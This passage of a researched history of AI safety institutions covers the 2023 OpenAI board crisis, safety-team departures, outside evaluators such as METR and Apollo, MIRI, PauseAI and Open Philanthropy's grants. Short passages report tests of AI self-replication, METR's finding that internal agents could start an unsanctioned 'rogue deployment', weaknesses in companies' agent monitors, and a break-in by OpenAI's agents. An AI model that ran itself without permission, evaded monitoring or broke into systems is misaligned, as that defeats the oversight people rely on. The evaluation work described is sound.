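On Sunday the board said it "firmly stands by its decision" and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to put her name on the statement. She had moved to rehire Altman, and that evening the two began texting, exchanging 78 messages over 14 hours. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had found another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch whom Murati called "rando twitch guy".

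By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. Staff signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. About 500 people had signed that morning, according to early reports, and more than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually did. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that he said he "deeply regrets" his actions. He later testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

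The letter is strong evidence that the staff wanted to save the company, but weaker evidence that they thought Altman was honest. Murati signed it after giving Sutskever most of his evidence against Altman. Employees were also about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the sale might have fallen through if the company collapsed. Refusing to sign was also harder once most of their colleagues had signed.

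On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat, and former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers replaced the other directors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports Altman's testimony that he made the old board's departure a condition of going back. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and the new directors commissioned an outside investigation.

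### Why a board with full legal power lost

The directors had the authority to fire Altman but no way to make employees stay and work for his replacement. OpenAI's value came mostly from its researchers, its models and Microsoft's computers, and the board controlled little of this without the cooperation of the staff and Microsoft.

Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, had rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of AGI. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it could have carried on much as before. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology" and keep it from starting a new competitor.

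Money was not necessarily an obstacle either. While Microsoft was discussing the move, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The threat to leave could work without anyone spending this, as long as staff thought they could go without giving up everything they had earned and investors thought their shares might soon be worth very little.

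In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that people's freedom to leave wouldn't restrain whoever controlled the company. In 2023 nearly everyone at the company threatened to leave at once, and the board gave in. But the threat protected the chief executive from the board, which was supposed to restrain him.

The directors might still have won if Murati had backed them in public, since she knew more about the complaints than anyone else. Toner said Murati wouldn't serve unless the board made its decision look legitimate, and didn't see that her own support would do that. According to Toner, Murati wanted to know which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati blamed the board. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that the board hadn't followed a trustworthy process or been open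 about its reasons, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Both complaints seem fair. The directors needed to explain themselves, and a deputy could have confirmed much of what they said. Instead, staff had only a press release to weigh against their knowledge of the chief executive.

### The outside review and the 2026 testimony

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had the authority to fire Altman and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. But it found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." Taylor said the old directors had acted in good faith, OODA Loop (2024) reported.

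The summary also said that the firing didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, in which three of the six incidents involve safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors objected mainly to what Altman told them about the reviews and didn't think the models were dangerous. Murati, too, called her concerns "completely management related". The summary's distinction is still less reassuring than it sounds, because a board can't oversee safety if it gets wrong information about it.

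OpenAI never published the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that Altman had favoured Taylor for the board before the firing and that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about him. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and opposed at least two. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

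Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he stood by his charge that Altman lied persistently, and called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. He owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares at the time and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had strong financial reasons to defend Altman, which makes his criticism more credible.

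Altman testified the next day and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to California Insider. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". Musk's lawyer pointed out that Altman now ran both the company and the foundation that supervises it, and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

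Four former colleagues had by then accused Altman under oath of misleading people. Their accounts weren't independent, because the directors had relied partly on Murati and Sutskever. Still, the complaints about the start-up fund and ChatGPT involve things the directors should have known and had to find out for themselves. The board had good reason to distrust Altman, but it handled the firing so badly that he came back in a stronger position.

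### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". Because the promise covered only computing power secured by then, the promised amount would soon be much less than 20% of OpenAI's total.

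The team apparently didn't get even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and never came close to providing the promised amount. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. OpenAI's rejection of smaller requests would still need explaining even if, as it could argue, a small new team can't use a fifth of a company's computers straight away.

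Sutskever had barely been seen at the office since the firing, and he and Leike both announced their departures in mid-May. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and said it would spread the work across its research groups. This left nobody with a protected budget for a problem that OpenAI had called one of the most important of our time, though safety researchers may influence a model more when they sit with the people building it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic that month to lead similar research, and John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, followed him in August.

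Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before that, which would spare it the commercial pressure Leike had complained about. Calcalist reported that it had raised more than $3 billion and that investors valued it at $32 billion.

Sutskever said under oath that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and that the company's purpose was "a new and different kind of research." He didn't describe it as a protest against OpenAI, though it looks like one. His account may well be true, but he could hardly have worked comfortably for Altman again after calling him a liar and trying to fire him.

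### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

A month before the team ended, OpenAI had fired one of its researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said that he sent the memo to some of the directors after a serious security incident, that the company gave him a formal warning, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his firing.

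As for the leak, he said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety and security for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI says Aschenbrenner's security concerns, including those he took to the board, didn't lead to his dismissal, and that it disagrees with many of his later claims about its work. It hasn't published the document he shared, so outsiders can't tell whether it contained real secrets. His concerns and the document could both have played a part. Sharing an internal document without permission is a normal reason to fire someone, but companies are more likely to enforce such rules against people who have annoyed them. He later started an investment fund that bets on rapid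 AI progress.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign its usual promise never to criticize the company. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

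The threat worked because OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock exchange. Staff could usually sell them only when the company organized a sale, and the documents let OpenAI exclude former employees from these sales or cancel their shares. Vox reported in May that departing employees also had little time to consider the terms.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to cancel shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel them. This doesn't prove he lied, since chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. But the terms could keep people quiet without being enforced, and they were in use during the months when outsiders most wanted to know what had happened at OpenAI. The company released former employees from the ban, and Kokotajlo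 kept his shares.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies, nearly all from OpenAI, published a letter asking the companies to stop banning criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI.

He also gave the best-known figure on the departures. In August 2024 he told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, taking the number from about 30 to about 16. He didn't think the people who left had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

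This was one former employee's headcount, made four months after he had left. He published no list, and the count depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher, since OpenAI also employed people who worked on misuse and on the reliability of its current products. In a group of 30, reclassifying three people changes the result by ten percentage points. Not everyone left in protest, and OpenAI was losing other people too, with only three of its 11 founders remaining by then. Still, Fortune named several of those who had left, including Schulman, and Kokotajlo had worked closely with this group. The estimate is probably about right for the people most worried about AGI, but it shouldn't be applied to all of OpenAI's safety staff.

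### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and later exits

On 25 September 2024, Murati, research chief Bob McGrew and research vice-president Barret Zoph announced they were leaving OpenAI. None of the three publicly cited safety concerns as a reason. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, described Altman as scrambling to explain the departures. Zoph helped Murati found Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

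Miles Brundage left a month later. He had advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, and he wrote that neither was, nor was any other leading laboratory. He wanted to publish more freely and be less biased than an employee can be. OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team and moved its members elsewhere. His departure was friendlier than Leike's. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

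Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, left soon afterwards and testified for Musk's side in 2026. She discussed a model that hadn't gone through OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviews models before release. She didn't think the model had been very risky, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

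In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization, moved the half-dozen or so members to other teams and made Achiam its chief futurist. The closure matters much less than the end of Superalignment, because Mission Alignment had no comparable research programme or promise of computing power. But Mission Alignment was the third team with a long-term safety or mission role that OpenAI had closed in under two years.

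By then, people were leaving over a wider range of issues. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned that month over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, left in March over its deal with the Pentagon. Andrea Vallone, who had studied how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, had moved to Anthropic in January. OpenAI also hired from Anthropic, recruiting Dylan Scandinaro in February to run preparedness, its work on preventing catastrophic harm from its models.

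## Work with AI companies, inspect them or try to stop them

Some people who leave an AI company because they fear what it is building join another one, as Jan Leike did. Others test models from outside, and some campaign for governments to stop the work. People who agree about the danger have repeatedly fallen out over which of these to do.

Companies decide how to train, guard and release their models, so someone inside one can get a release delayed without waiting for a new law. Insiders also see models first. Inspectors reply that companies shouldn't grade their own work. A tester who takes no position on how fast AI should advance may get access that companies would refuse a campaigner, and governments are more likely to believe the results. Campaigners think both approaches miss the main problem. If nobody knows how to make the next models safe, an accurate test won't make them safe,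 and a company that stops alone will fall behind. Campaigners believe that only an international halt would be enough, and that governments won't consider one while experts ask for something milder.

The strategies also conflict. Companies expect insiders to be discreet and can refuse to work with inspectors who embarrass them, while campaigners need people with inside knowledge to speak plainly.

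### From OpenAI to ARC and METR

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. He left to do more theoretical work and announced his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), on 27 April 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. There was no public quarrel, but he had signed OpenAI's usual promise not to criticize it. He confirmed this publicly only in September 2026, when LessWrong readers asked him.

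Beth Barnes, another OpenAI alignment researcher, left in 2022 to form an evaluation team at ARC, according to PrivacyTools' *METR*. The team, ARC Evals, tested whether a model could keep itself running on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Staff told the model what tools it had, gave it a task such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and repeatedly asked for its next action. They carried out actions that were safe and legal, and faked the results of any that could do real harm. When a model tried to email someone, for instance, a researcher received the email and replied. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps, though the team warned that its tests weren't yet robust.

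In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR's *Updates*.

ARC Evals' split from ARC was peaceful, mainly because there was little to divide. Barnes already ran the team, which ARC Evals described as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work. ARC's researchers worked on theory, while her team needed engineers and agreements with AI companies. Christiano, who ran ARC, was advising her project and had no obvious reason to keep it. Neither group thought the other was making AI more dangerous, and neither owned shares or a valuable model to fight over. OpenAI's founders had argued over all of these things.

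### Testing companies that can refuse

METR has to persuade companies to let it see their models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave ARC several early versions but not the final one, and ARC couldn't retrain any of them to bring out hidden abilities. Under a confidentiality agreement, the team had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR later asked people, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It called these tests informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

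METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free access to their models. An earlier appeal for money in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from employees of the leading companies.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's raw reasoning, and see unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could have made one that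 was very hard to stop.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the concessions METR made for this access. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. Companies could also remove or anonymize their unpublished information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the cuts mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant.

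Leaving out claims you can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is more worrying, because a poor ranking might finally make a careless company improve. One reader of the report commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. That seems right, although METR has gained some leverage. The companies had the right to approve some earlier reports, but not the public report. In March a METR researcher reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same for OpenAI's. In between, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

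METR also has to keep its partners' secrets from most of its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. MIRI and Conjecture had similar rules for their own ideas.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, charges AI companies for its evaluations. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should earn a fair market price. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation, with money from investors and a new team to build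 monitoring products. It reserved a board seat for an independent director who is allowed to put the mission first, and gave it to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety.

Apollo's rules would stop the crudest conflicts, but a company that dislikes its results can still hire someone else next time, and Apollo would then lose both access and income. METR would lose only access, so its arrangement looks better for independence, provided donors keep paying for it. METR staff have also helped write AEF-1, a standard for the independence and access of outside evaluators, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

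Some critics think evaluations are a distraction. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay aimed partly at Apollo, argues that evaluations make sense only if the law requires them and requires companies to act on alarming results. No such law existed, and the essay argues that evaluation work was drawing effort away from passing one. The case for legal requirements is strong. ARC Evals itself wrote that a company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether to release a model that could cause a global catastrophe, but under voluntary testing it still is. The claim that evaluation work diverts effort from legislation is harder to accept, because lawmakers can't require tests that nobody has invented. Miles Brundage, who founded an auditing institute after leaving OpenAI, is trying to make outside scrutiny more rigorous. With many co-authors, Brundage (2026) argued that AI gets less rigorous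 outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### Christiano returns to OpenAI

Christiano later joined the US government's AI testing office, and in September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a full director only of the nonprofit and has no vote on the company's board. He also joined the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

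Christiano (2026) didn't present joining OpenAI's board as a vote of confidence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He feared that AI would soon do AI research by itself and improve too fast for anyone to keep up. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought acceptable safety would need national and international coordination, but that companies could meanwhile do a lot on their own, including slowing down.

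OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gives the committee formal power to halt the release of a model. But a reader pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, before any release. This is a serious problem for Christiano's own argument, since AI could automate research without ever being released to the public. Formal power may also not be enough, since the board that fired Sam Altman had full legal power and he still returned as CEO.

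One critic who had also been affiliated with OpenAI resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley where Christiano's ideas were influential. The critic thought AGI companies had "heavily captured" AI safety, and took Christiano's new role as a commitment not to talk honestly about those companies. Christiano's statement that OpenAI was off track counts against this, though readers noted that he had softened his tone because he was now a director. Another reader thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to influence powerful institutions while others stay independent.

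To help OpenAI from inside, Christiano has given up evaluating any company's models at the government testing office. He remains a senior adviser there but will take no part in anything that involves OpenAI. That could be a good trade if the committee uses its power, but not if it mostly gives advice.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Forecasters can also divide over strategy, even though they can try to predict AI progress without saying whether it is good. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, has supplied figures to people who disagree sharply about the future. In April 2025 its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a start-up called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn jobs by trial and error, and hoped this would eventually automate the whole economy.

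Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." On the Effective Altruism Forum, users complained that money meant for AI safety had paid for three people to learn how to speed AI up. One asked whether an organization whose views change should return donations it hasn't yet spent. Others compared the founders with Anthropic's.

The founders said in their defence that they thought they were doing good. They expected automation to bring explosive growth, much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine, and they wanted this to happen as soon as possible. They found the usual arguments about AI risk weak. Barnett said that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work rather than from the "geniuses in a data center" that some AI companies hope to build. An investor in Mechanize argued that AI that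 does ordinary jobs is much less worrying than those geniuses.

That distinction is doubtful, because an agent that learns to plan, use a computer and recover from mistakes in an ordinary job can use the same skills in AI research.

The charge of treason is weaker, because treason requires a broken promise and nobody in the discussion pointed to one. All three had been openly sceptical about AI risk for some time. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch, said he had helped start it to get better evidence about AI, and that the evidence had made him more sceptical too. He favoured faster development, but stressed that his staff held a range of views. Several readers concluded that they had assumed Epoch was a safety organization because it worked near safety organizations and asked the same people for money.

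Still, donors had a reasonable complaint if they thought they were paying for safety, because someone who spends years measuring what AI agents can't do learns what a company should train them to do next. Epoch publicly wished the founders luck and continued its work. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that its main safety-minded funder continued to support it.

### MIRI turns to advocacy

While Epoch's founders were losing interest in AI risk, MIRI was becoming less hopeful that research could deal with it. In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive the year before, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that he thought it very unlikely that researchers would solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to talk about extinction, so an international agreement to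 halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI looked more achievable than before. MIRI made policy its main aim, with public communication to support it and research usually third.

This optimism was relative at best. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it wanted governments to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) set the goal of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and said nothing less would prevent destruction. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the research.

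According to a footnote in Bourgon's update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They wanted people to make themselves smarter first, for example by copying human minds onto computers, and leave the problem to their smarter successors. The halt would have to last long enough for this to happen. A reader objected that copying minds was probably many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why the halt must be long, but a long halt is also much harder to negotiate and enforce.

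MIRI's agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematics of ideal reasoning, did not fit this plan well. In April 2024 MIRI said it was still supporting several technical research programmes. Later that year Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team left to work independently. The stated reason was MIRI's turn to policy. Near the end of the year, a member of MIRI's communications staff wrote that the institute's research now consisted of a new technical governance team and some alignment work, "though much less than before".

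If MIRI was right about the deadline, it made little sense to keep funding theory that might take decades. But the halt was supposed to give someone time to solve alignment, and a group that lets its theorists go will have less to offer if it gets that time. Another reader of the update predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. The prediction about politics now looks too pessimistic. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, though many groups besides MIRI had campaigned for something like it, and governments haven't agreed to a halt.

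### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI has chapters in several countries, and Elmore leads a separate American organization, PauseAI US. Both organizations keep to legal protest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to break the law nonviolently, for example by blocking entrances. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence.

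Civil disobedience has a good record in other causes. Going to jail shows that a protester believes the danger is urgent, and a trial lets them argue their case in public. Reichstadter had already chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge to protest over abortion rights. But PauseAI wants to persuade legislators and voters, and arrests can put both off. A leader can also enforce a ban on all lawbreaking more easily than a limit on which laws members may break.

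Stop AI's members protested repeatedly at OpenAI, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. In November 2025, someone working on the group's legal defence served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in San Francisco. Later that month, the group broke with Kirchner.

Two members said the trouble began at a planning meeting on 16 November, when Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording for a demonstration and walked out. Stop AI said in a public statement, partly reproduced by Techdirt, that he then assaulted a member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money. The member was Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Stop AI also said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and that Hall feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies.

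Early on 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. That day, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay inside. Goldman reported that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the offices and "murder people". OpenAI's security team told staff it saw no sign of an active threat, and Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* noted that it wasn't yet clear whether Kirchner had made the threats.

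The lockdown and Kirchner's post are established facts. The assault and the threats are allegations, which Kirchner hadn't answered in court because he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI had an interest in distancing itself from him, but publicly accusing its co-founder was also embarrassing, and a group that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet.

Both groups came under suspicion again that April, after someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years. It said none was an explicit call to violence, though one read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never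 been a member.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized both groups, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can push anxious young people into violence even if nobody calls for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping violent extremists with people who want regulation or a pause. They could both be right, because a campaign can raise the risk that a stranger turns violent without being responsible for what he does. Leaders who believe extinction is close can hardly avoid saying so, but they can be strict about violence among their members, and PauseAI's early refusal to allow lawbreaking now looks prudent.

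When the attack happened, Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress. Stop AI had five co-leaders and was still protesting outside AI companies in San Francisco. It said it had removed both of its founders in 2025.

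## What donors decided

Most of the nonprofits in these disputes have depended on a few rich people. Open Philanthropy, which mainly gave away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid for work at MIRI, OpenAI and Epoch AI. Jaan Tallinn backed some of the same groups, as did Sam Bankman-Fried for most of 2022. People in the field disagree about whether the money went to the best research or whether a few donors chose which groups and ideas would last.

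Donors have to choose which research to fund before they know whether it will prevent a catastrophe, so they judge the papers and the people. Open Philanthropy did this with unusual care, commissioning outside reviews of MIRI's papers, publishing its doubts and funding competing approaches. On this view, groups that struggled to raise money mostly hadn't convinced well-informed people that their work was good.

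The other side answers that these well-informed people were few, knew each other and sometimes worked on rival ideas. A donor can also leave for reasons unrelated to research, such as bankruptcy or embarrassment, and a group with one main donor may not survive the loss.

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In 2010 Holden Karnofsky wrote on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, that AI posed enormous risks but the Singularity Institute wasn't a strong place to donate. He set out his full case in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Dario Amodei and Cari Tuna were among those who commented on a draft.

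Karnofsky thought even a "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built one, with a formal argument that its goals were good, and that 100 brilliant experts had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. He called software an agent if it carries out the best-scoring action itself. He thought AGI could probably work as a tool, and could then help people design a safe agent. He argued that if the institute had any effect, it was making extinction more likely by encouraging people to build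 agents.

He thought it more likely that its theory would have no effect. He estimated a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

He was just as critical of the organization. He thought it had few impressive endorsements, seemed to consider itself unusually rational without the achievements to prove it, and spent most of its time on things other than AI research. The theft it suffered in 2009 equaled more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money into a fund for later use, and thought this would be better even for the institute's own mission.

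Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered in July in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He argued that tools have hidden dangers too, so building one safely takes the same experts as building a safe agent. He added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build tools instead of agents, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

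Both men were partly right. The chatbots of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected, and people got a lot of use out of them. Companies then turned them into agents because agents can do more work.

Muehlhauser conceded nearly all the criticism of the institute's management. Since September 2011 the institute had added a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and several people to check its bank accounts. He said many of these ideas were in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

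These changes began before Karnofsky's critique, so he can't take credit for them. They also complicate his advice to withhold money. A commenter on the critique, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, admitted being unable to run the organization and said it had lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. Muehlhauser pointed out that most of the improvements cost very little, but an institute that had run out of money in 2010 couldn't have made them.

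In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, turned to technical research, which addressed the complaint about how it spent its time. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a MIRI representative told Karnofsky that other groups were now doing the community-building and strategy work that had been MIRI's focus for most of its history.

### Four grants to MIRI

GiveWell's work on such causes became Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight outside computer scientists reviewed most of them, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

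Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because it wasn't sure its reviewers were right and partly to recognize MIRI's early writing on alignment. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest to date.

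The advisers' warning about deep learning looks very good now. But two of the four, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked on deep learning and later co-founded Anthropic, and people tend to judge their own approach favorably. Paul Christiano, who had thought about MIRI's problems for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about its work. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. This may have been true, but a group making no progress could have made the same prediction.

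Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected, to $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), one big reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction" by an outstanding machine-learning researcher who wasn't named. Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given its advisers' opinions as a whole.

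Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) announced $2.65 million for MIRI over two years, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy added $7.7 million over two years. A committee set both amounts, and each time Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before. MIRI (2020) expected the new grant and the rest of the 2019 one to cover about 60% of its budget for the next two years, and credited $1.46 million of the new grant to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo. A later update to Karnofsky's *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019) says that Delo never paid anything, because Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after prosecutors charged him, and that Moskovitz and Tuna covered the full amount.

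These grants are good evidence that funding depended on more than research results. Open Philanthropy's support rose from $500,000 to about $4.4 million a year, although its stated view of MIRI barely changed after 2017. By 2020 MIRI was keeping most new results private, so outsiders could check less of its work than in 2016. The committee may have known more than the public. But in December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI said its main private project had largely failed.

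Open Philanthropy had said it was paying for a "nontrivial chance" of something extremely valuable. That is a reasonable defence of funding MIRI, since a donor who backs long shots should expect most of them to fail, but it doesn't explain why MIRI deserved so much more in 2020 than in 2017.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's four general grants to MIRI came to $14.6 million. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI twice that in one go.

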